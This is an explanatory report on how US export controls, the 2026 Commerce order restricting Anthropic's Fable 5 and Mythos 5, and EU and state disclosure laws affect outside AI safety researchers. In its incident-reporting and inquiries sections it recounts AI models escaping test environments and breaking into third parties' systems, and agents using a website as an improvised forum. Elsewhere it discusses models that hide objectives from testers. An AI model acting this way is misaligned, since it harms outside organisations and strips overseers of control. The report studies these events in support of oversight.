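A licence to train models would not automatically allow a nonprofit to share them. If it gave the weights to another laboratory, it would lose control over their security, and a regulator might require a separate application. It could instead let other researchers run their tests on its own machines. They could then check the result without taking a copy of the weights, but they would depend on the nonprofit for access.

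## US export controls on chips, model weights and access by foreign researchers

A nonprofit may need a government licence to share a model's weights with a recipient abroad or a foreign citizen working in the same building. The requirement comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The regulations have no revenue threshold and no blanket exemption for universities, but they exclude published information and fundamental research, which together cover most academic work.

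These exclusions protect what researchers produce, but not their supply of chips or their access to closed models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. The company withdrew both for all users, including American universities, and the more widely available one stayed offline for more than two weeks.

### Exports, deemed exports and releases

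According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly every item in the United States is "subject to the EAR", as are US-made items abroad. Whether an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as emailing source code to a colleague in Toronto. A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A foreign person is anyone other than a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Most international students are therefore foreign persons, but a German professor with a green card is not.

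The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

Releasing technology or source code means revealing it by letting a foreign person inspect an item or by exchanging the information in speech or writing. If a researcher in a Boston laboratory shows controlled source code to an Indian postdoc there, that is a deemed export to India. Letting the postdoc only run the finished program is not a deemed export, because the rule doesn't cover object code, the machine-readable version of a program.

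Model weights do not clearly belong to either category of code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 case, says that access to weights is probably a release of technology. Interpretability researchers who receive a closed model's weights are therefore more exposed to the deemed-export rule than red-teamers who only send prompts.

Export rules are looser for storing data abroad than for sharing it. Keeping unclassified code or weights on a foreign server does not count as an export if a group encrypts them end to end to federal standards and does not deliberately store them in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

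### Published information

Under *§ 734.7 Published* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website or handing it out at an open conference is enough. Published material is no longer subject to the EAR, although encryption software has some rules of its own.

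The definition also covers some material that is not yet public. An author can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers if she intends it to be made public once accepted. A Stanford researcher who plans to publish a paper on deceptive models can therefore send the draft to her co-author in Beijing without a licence.

Releasing open weights for anyone to download and share is publication in this sense. A research-only licence that bans redistribution probably does not meet the definition, because it restricts further dissemination. Such a licence can also make a group ineligible for open-source relief under the EU's AI Act. The consequence in the United States is usually milder, since the weights become subject to the EAR but may still not need an export licence.

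### When a university project keeps the research exclusion

The fundamental research exclusion covers work before publication, so students from any country can discuss unfinished results in a laboratory meeting. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes technology and software from export controls if they come from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics of a kind that people in the field normally publish and share widely. It stops qualifying if the researchers agree to limits meant to protect a company's proprietary interests or national security.

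Research at a company laboratory can also meet the definition of fundamental research, but the definition suits universities best. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describe a large segment of academic research as fundamental, and add that work intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

Suppose a company pays a US university laboratory to study how deception spreads in an open-weight model, and two of the doctoral students are Chinese citizens. The university could check its position in five steps:

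1. Separate information from equipment. The exclusion covers only information and software, as University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* warns, so GPUs that the laboratory ships abroad stay controlled.
2. Check what the laboratory received. The exclusion covers the results of research, not controlled technology that somebody supplied to make the research possible. The open-weight model is already published, but the sponsor's private source code is not.
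3. Check whether the researchers are free to publish. A sponsor's right to veto unwelcome findings ends the exclusion.
4. Check whether the agreement limits who may take part.
5. If the exclusion does not apply, find out whether that particular technology needs a licence for China. Much technology does not.

The exact wording of the sponsor's terms matters, because BIS permits some reviews before publication but not others.

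| Term in the agreement | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|
| The sponsor may check the paper only for confidential information it supplied | Kept |
| The sponsor may delay the paper temporarily to protect patent rights | Kept |
| The sponsor must approve the findings | Lost until the restriction ends |
| A company bars foreign nationals from the team to protect its secrets | Probably lost |
| A US agency funding the work restricts participation by non-US citizens | Kept if the group satisfies the agency's controls and is free to publish |
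| The contract contains a general reminder to obey export law | Kept |

Universities and laboratories are often stricter than the regulation about accepting limits on foreign staff. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its researchers that they lose the exclusion if they accept any citizenship-based limit on the team. BIS's rule is more lenient for government-funded projects, as the table shows, but a university that follows the stricter rule avoids having to exclude its own students or prove that it satisfied every control.

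The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, lists further limits, including collaborations with sanctioned parties and research conducted outside the United States. The second goes beyond BIS's definition, which has no geographical limit.

The exclusion gives safety researchers less legal protection when they withhold results they consider too dangerous to publish. If a group discovers a powerful attack on a model's safeguards and decides to keep the method secret, the method loses the exclusion and becomes subject to the EAR, whereas posting it online would have put it outside the regulations. A short delay while the developer fixes the fault is easier to defend, especially if the researchers chose it themselves and remain free to publish. Even a permanently secret method needs a licence only if a specific control covers it, so losing the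 exclusion is seldom a practical obstacle.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the first US controls aimed specifically at model weights. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send any other country the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so no existing model was affected.

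The rule did not control open weights, so researchers could continue to download, modify and republish open models of any size. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so that the threshold would rise as open models improved.

A closed model derived from an open one could come under the rule only if the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. At the prices used for earlier estimates, 2.5 × 10^25 operations would cost about $43 million, far more than any ordinary academic fine-tune.

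The rule could have required a US university that received a company's closed weights for interpretability work to get a licence before a foreign student could work on them. It exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of organisations headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries, but doctoral students and visiting fellows might not have met that description.

BIS also extended its chip controls to the whole world, but outside China and other countries of concern, each final recipient could import up to about 1,700 high-end GPUs a year without a licence. That would have been enough for a cluster the size of Harvard's Kempner Institute, and far more than ordinary research groups use.

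Large national facilities could have exceeded the annual licence-free allowance. Switzerland was not among the 18 partner countries, so it would have needed to apply for a licence to import 10,000 high-end GPUs for its universities in one year, nearly six times the allowance. The order would have used a fifth of Switzerland's quota of roughly 50,000 GPUs. BIS planned to approve most such applications until a country's quota ran out.

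On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Commerce had not finished repealing it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), even though officials had orders to ignore it. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

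### Chip controls now in force

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse a licence for any chip above its thresholds. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), it now considers some of these chips case by case, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, if the buyer and seller meet certain security requirements. The new policy depends on a chip's processing performance and memory bandwidth, according to Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), and does not cover the most powerful chips. A Chinese university may therefore be able to buy an H200, but only with a licence.

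A rule in force since 19 November 2026 has changed the export controls affecting universities in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS restored its earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries that raise security or arms-embargo concerns. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China.

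The licence requirement covers universities as well as companies in the five countries, unless they qualify for another exception. Recipients in those countries that are headquartered in the United States do not need a licence, but the exporter must report the transaction. A US university's campus in Singapore could probably use that exclusion, but the National University of Singapore could not.

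The November rule also covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop customers from avoiding chip controls by renting the same chips in third countries. A Chinese safety group that rents a few GPUs in Malaysia could reasonably argue that its use is not significant, but the data centre might still turn it away to avoid having to check.

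Chip export controls cause few problems for American universities at home. Buying GPUs for a campus in Massachusetts is not an export, and a foreign student who runs experiments on them does not receive controlled chip technology by doing so. The controls mostly affect American researchers through their partners abroad, since a colleague in São Paulo or Beijing may lack the hardware to repeat an experiment.

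### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered everyone outside the United States and foreign persons inside it, including Anthropic's staff. Commerce acted after another company reported a weakness in the safeguards. According to Axios' *Scoop*, an administration official said the government had already tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

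The letter to Anthropic took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness was minor and that other public models had the same capabilities. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

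| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to the public | Available to selected partners |
| 12 June | Disabled for everyone | Disabled for everyone |
| 26 June | Still disabled | Commerce allows access for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | Commerce withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Available worldwide again | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

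An annex to the 26 June letter named the permitted organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Four days later he announced that the controls "are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal explicitly covered deemed exports, so foreign researchers in the United States no longer needed a licence either.

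In the meantime Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. It acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new version blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. On 30 June the company was still negotiating with the government about restoring access to Mythos for its wider group of partners, including those abroad.

### The legal grounds and the dispute over remote use

The order looked much like the compulsory licensing that President Trump had declined to authorise in his executive order on frontier AI ten days earlier, but Commerce based it on older export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it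 needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

BIS can give that notice privately in an "is informed" letter. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. The second ground has a serious weakness because the military-intelligence regulation concerns specific countries, while the order covered a student in London as well as one in Beijing.

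A more basic objection is that using a model remotely does not export it. A deemed export requires a release that reveals technology or source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown notes that three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control when no technology or source code was transferred.

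A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power to regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power under current law. That inference is fairly weak, since legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle doubt about whether it already exists. BIS's own published opinions are better evidence.

Commerce's strongest argument for the order would be that extensive access amounts to a transfer, because a foreign competitor could distil the model from its answers. The Harvard essay compares distillation with recovering source code from object code, which is difficult but possible. The deemed-export rule excludes object code despite that possibility, so the possibility of extraction alone should not turn access into a release.

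The comparison works best for foreign users inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, so the exclusion would not apply to a user in Paris. But that user receives only the model's answers, not the model in any form, and Commerce would still have to explain what item had left the country.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop an item the EAR controls. That theory avoids the dispute over release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would support a narrow rule against giving foreign users certain technical instructions. But it fits the June letter poorly, because the letter restricted the models themselves and would have stopped a foreign student from asking Fable to proofread an essay.

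The exclusion for published information creates another difficulty for Commerce. Public use of Fable was a release only if it revealed the technology behind the model, and in that case Anthropic could argue that it had published the technology by offering the model to everyone. Commerce could reply that the technology was not available without restrictions, because Anthropic's terms limit what customers may do with the model's answers. Anthropic could not use the publication argument for Mythos, which was never available to the public.

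The objection is strong for researchers who use a closed model through a website or API, but much weaker for those who receive the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as the difference between access to a capability and possession of a technology. BIS avoided the problem in its November chip rule by controlling the hardware inside data centres instead of classifying each customer's remote use as an export.

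### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion claimed a contractual right to the model, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

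Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court never ruled whether remote use is an export, so Commerce could make the same argument again.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June to warn that the order could affect researchers as well as developers and other users (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Among twelve questions, they asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for new emerging-technology controls, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They also asked which outside evaluators had helped with the technical assessment and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.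 They requested answers by 26 June.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, answered some of these points at a House hearing in July. He said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the government had assessed the risk itself, and referred to Commerce's AI testing centre when members asked who had done the analysis. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate with voluntary pre-release testing.

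### What the episode meant for researchers

The best-documented effect is that nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 between the evening of 12 June and 1 July, including US citizens, whom the order did not cover. Universities and nonprofits with Fable accounts therefore lost access along with businesses. The models had been out for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, which probably limited the damage to research.

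Published accounts of the episode do not identify a university project, student or independent evaluation that suffered a measurable loss. Legion's complaint documents only a company's objections. The lack of reported losses is weak evidence that researchers were unharmed, since a group that lost two weeks of experiments would have little reason to announce it. But nobody has yet produced evidence that the order seriously damaged safety research.

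It is also unclear whether the 26 June list of permitted organisations included any research organisation. Axios did not name a university or independent evaluator on it. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, Anthropic described those on the list as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A university hospital or security laboratory could fit that description, but a nonprofit studying deception in AI models probably would not.

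Under the partial reopening, foreign employees of listed organisations could use Mythos, but the quoted terms did not mention students or visiting researchers. If a university had been listed, a foreign doctoral student on its payroll might have qualified, while one funded by an outside scholarship might not have.

Institutes outside the US were in a worse position. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch, as had several private organisations. Under the order, a foreign institute needed a licence to test either model again, and the exceptions announced on 26 June covered only organisations on the list. No public account shows whether the UK institute had to stop any work. If it did, Anthropic would have lost an experienced tester just as it was redesigning the safeguards.

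If the order had lasted, the companies would probably have started checking users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such checks. Americans could then have regained access while their foreign colleagues remained barred. A university with a shared account would have had to separate its users by citizenship and residency, or give up the model for everyone.

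The fundamental research exclusion would have helped little with that, because it protects the results of a study, and the researchers would have needed the model to do the study. They could have published everything they had already learned about Fable and discussed it with foreign colleagues, but the exclusion would not have given them a right to keep using the model.

The order may also discourage people from reporting weaknesses. Red-teamers normally expect a developer to fix the fault they find, but in this case a report led to the model being withdrawn from all users. A foreign researcher might hesitate to report a similar fault if she could lose access to the model she studies as a result. Concealing a serious fault would leave other users at risk, but there is no evidence yet that anyone has held back a report for fear of losing access.

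These risks are a reason to choose an open-weight model for a long study where one is good enough. An open-weight model cannot replace a closed model in a study of the closed model's own safeguards. Anyone who tested Fable's safeguards in its first three days would have had to repeat the tests in July.

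## What disclosure laws give outside researchers

A researcher who loses access to a closed model can still read what its developer has published about it. Laws in the EU and three US states now make large developers write much more about their models and safety practices, but only regulators see a good part of it.

Most of these requirements are new. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

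### The documents and who can read them

| Document | Who can read it | What the public does not see | What an outside researcher could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | Everyone | Redacted trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Changes between versions; whether published tests follow the stated method |
| Transparency report on a new model (California, New York) | Everyone | The same | Claims about the released model's behaviour, if the developer describes its tests in enough detail |
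| Summary of risks from internal use (California, New York) | State officials | All of it | Nothing |
| Critical safety incident report (California, New York) | State officials | All of it, apart from anonymised yearly totals | Broad trends at most |
| EU public summary of training content | Everyone | Detail beyond what the template requires | Whether the developer used a particular well-known dataset |
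| EU technical documentation and safety reports | The AI Office | All of it, unless the developer publishes a version | Nothing |
| EU serious incident report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | All of it, unless somebody discloses it | Nothing |

In California, a large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company could therefore probably comply by describing a vague threshold or a weak test. Researchers can still hold a company to what it wrote, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty.

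The most useful part of a transparency report is the summary of risk assessments that large developers must add. It must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but California does not require companies to publish the test questions, the model's answers or the scoring code.

The California law lets developers redact any document they publish under it, either for the reasons in the table or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York has the same rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Readers can therefore usually tell that something is missing, but California gives them no procedure for requesting it.

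Outsiders learn least about models that companies use internally before release. Large developers send summaries of the risks from this internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office may show them only to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies disclose information about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They intend the list for both public documents and confidential reports, so some of this information could reach researchers if companies adopted the proposal voluntarily.

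The public training summary is the main document that the EU AI Act requires developers to publish about a general-purpose model. It can help researchers judge test scores. If a company names a dataset that contains the test questions, a high score may partly reflect memorisation. If it names no such dataset, the questions could still have been on web pages it collected. Researchers cannot rule this out even from the detailed Apertus summary, because it does not describe the team's web crawlers.

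Claims about danger are harder to check. A company might report that its new model gives no significant help with making a pathogen. To repeat the test, a researcher would need to know the questions, the scoring method, and whether the company had switched off the safeguards. She could put her own questions to the released model, but its safeguards would probably block many of them. If her result differed, she could not tell whether the company was wrong or had tested a different configuration.

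### What studies of company disclosures found

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship model and their practices. Seven companies submitted reports for the index. For the other six, the team searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then clarify or correct the record, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

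The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and training compute, and they disclosed least about the models that probably used the most compute.

The results on evaluations matter most to safety researchers:

| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Published evaluations of the model's capabilities | 12 |
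| Released the code and prompts needed to repeat them | 2 |
| Tested for risks before release and reported the results at release | 4 |
| Published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce | 1 |
| Published evidence on how well their safeguards work | 3 |
| Disclosed how far training data overlapped with the tests | 0 |

Most companies therefore published results that outsiders could not reproduce. The team finished scoring in December 2025, just before California's law took effect, so the index provides a baseline for later comparison but cannot show whether the law worked.

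In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how developers change their safety frameworks. The study is the closest available evidence on the frameworks that California now requires, although it also covers voluntary versions from before the law. Zhu collected 43 versions from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it.

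Under a strict standard, 64% of the material changes were silent, meaning that the account did not identify what had changed and in which direction. Under a lenient standard, which accepted a mention of the general subject, 30% were silent. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and 70% of these were silent under the strict standard, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened one.

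The exact percentages are less certain than they look. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and models also did the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no second person coded the documents independently. Agreement between runs of the same model shows that the model was consistent, but it is weaker evidence that the coding was right. During the review, Zhu moved 46 changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which lowered only the lenient figure.

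California's rule on revisions does not solve this problem. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu objects that the justification explains why a framework changed but may not list what changed. Researchers can compare the versions only if they have the old one. The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company removed the three earlier texts from the site that hosts the framework. Developers also replaced nine of the files Zhu collected with altered text under the same address or version label.

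A marked-up comparison, or redline, would fix most of this with little effort. Anthropic already publishes one for revisions of its main voluntary policy. When Zhu traced one such revision, the redline marked all five material changes among 61 commitments. It did not distinguish material edits from other edits, but a reader could find them.

### Incident reports

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York will require a report within 72 hours of when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so. Both states require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

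These deadlines apply to a narrow set of events. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, as do some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A model could therefore break out of its test environment and damage another company's computers without causing a reportable incident.

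Members of the public, including outside researchers, can also report incidents to the state. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. It will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. If only a few companies report a handful of incidents, this information will hardly help researchers work out what went wrong.

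The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That assurance should make companies more willing to report, but it doesn't settle how bad an incident must be to count as serious.

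In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and reported it to the AI Office. It did not formally report an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers made that incident public in September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

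The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation, and that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly.

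*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Researchers therefore cannot treat the absence of a report as evidence that no incident occurred.

### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It did not name the companies. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

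By mid-October the AI Office was seeking more detail from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and from Anthropic about a Claude model that had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but even the AI Office, a regulator with legal powers, had found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

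According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question is directly relevant to safety research because many proposed safeguards depend on monitoring.

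The Commission has not published the companies' answers. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far, the public has learned the details of these incidents from the companies' statements and from outside investigators, such as the researchers behind the RubyGems disclosure.

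The Commission may also lack authority over some of what happened. Both break-ins occurred during tests, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act's research exemption covers them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiries as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies, companies might not have to report incidents involving unreleased models, the ones outsiders are least able to test.

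### Whistleblower protection

Employees can reveal what official documents leave out. California's new protection applies to "covered employees", defined in AGORA's copy of the law as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the disclosure law, a frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting it or use a contract to stop them.

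If a covered employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports and send those who use it monthly updates on the investigation. Employees in other jobs can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

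As written, the new protection does not cover independent contractors who red-team a model, staff of nonprofit evaluators, or academics with research access. A professor whom the developer also employs part-time could qualify, but only if her job there involves managing these risks.

The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects self-employed contractors, volunteers and trainees as well as employees, if they learn of a breach through their work. An evaluator under contract to a developer could therefore qualify, but an academic who tests a public model without ties to its developer would have a weaker claim.

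California's whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. An employee who gave the same information to a university laboratory could not rely on this protection. Reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the attorney general will publish anonymised, aggregated information about them each year.

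### Whether disclosure can replace access

Relying on disclosure has some advantages. Published reports are free to researchers and can describe expensive or dangerous tests that few outsiders could run. Companies do not have to hand over weights or switch off safeguards. The state laws' ban on materially false statements also gives companies a legal reason to be truthful. Researchers can answer some questions without access to the models. For example, the documents were enough for Zhu to check how companies described their revisions.

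A common objection to relying on disclosure is that outsiders cannot check a company's account of its model without access to the model. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) develops this argument for claims that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one, so more results of the same kind cannot show that the objective is absent, however carefully a company reports them.

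Seth and Sankarapu, of the company Lexsi Labs, reviewed 21 laws and other governance instruments. For each, they compared the access needed to check its safety claims with the access independent evaluators normally have. They rated the EU's duties for models with systemic risk as partly checkable if companies grant structured access. They gave California's SB 53 their lowest rating because checking claims about catastrophic capabilities would require access that evaluators do not have at scale. These ratings depend on their judgement of what each law implies, and SB 53 does not require a company to prove that its model has no hidden objectives.

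Seth and Sankarapu also cite research in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers needed access to the model's internals to build those detectors. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to settle such questions on its own, and that ordinary tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on demographic bias.

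Their argument is convincing for hidden objectives, but disclosure is still useful because access has gaps too. A researcher with an API account can test the released model, but she cannot see what an earlier version did inside the company's test environment. To learn that, she needs an honest incident report, an insider or somebody who noticed the damage. Disclosure can also help her decide what to test. Nine of the 13 companies in the transparency index published a list of the risks they considered, which an outsider could use to design tests or to spot a danger the company had overlooked.

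Regulators could check some of the companies' claims. In November, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results, Uuk reports. These checks would help outside researchers only if the AI Office published its findings.

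### Whether companies say less when they must publish

Disclosure laws may make companies more cautious about what they write. In California, a large developer can face penalties for breaking its own framework, so each additional promise adds legal risk. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers voluntary statements, such as a blog post about a dangerous test result. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this risk, but cautious lawyers may still be concerned.

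Private lawsuits create a similar incentive. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities partly because evidence of risk could increase their liability, while good capability results help sell the product. They also think copyright litigation discourages companies from describing their training data.

The average score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is poor evidence that disclosure laws led companies to disclose less, because the team also added 55 new indicators, tightened others and scored several companies for the first time. Only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though nothing links that decision to a disclosure law.

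Other results in the index suggest the opposite. Companies disclosed the most about subjects they were already expected to cover, by customers or by law, such as acceptable uses. Signatories of the EU's code of practice also scored slightly higher than other companies, although more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

Zhu found that most changes to companies' frameworks weakened them. Companies may be promising less because their promises have become enforceable, or they may be dropping commitments that proved impractical or that competitors had not matched. Anthropic now keeps a compliance framework, worded much like California's statute, alongside its voluntary policy. A company with two such documents could limit its legally enforceable promises to the narrower one, and researchers could look for this by comparing the texts.

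Legislators have tried to make it less risky for companies to be candid by keeping incident reports confidential. This probably leads companies to tell regulators more but researchers less. A better test of the overall effect would score the same companies' documents from before and after January 2026 against the same criteria. The next transparency index could provide one if its indicators stay the same.

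## Outside researchers' access to closed models and protection for publishing findings

A researcher who wants to check a company's published test results, or look for a fault the company missed, needs to test the model herself. If the model is closed, she needs either the company's consent or a law that overrides its refusal.

### Exemptions, rights of access and safe harbours

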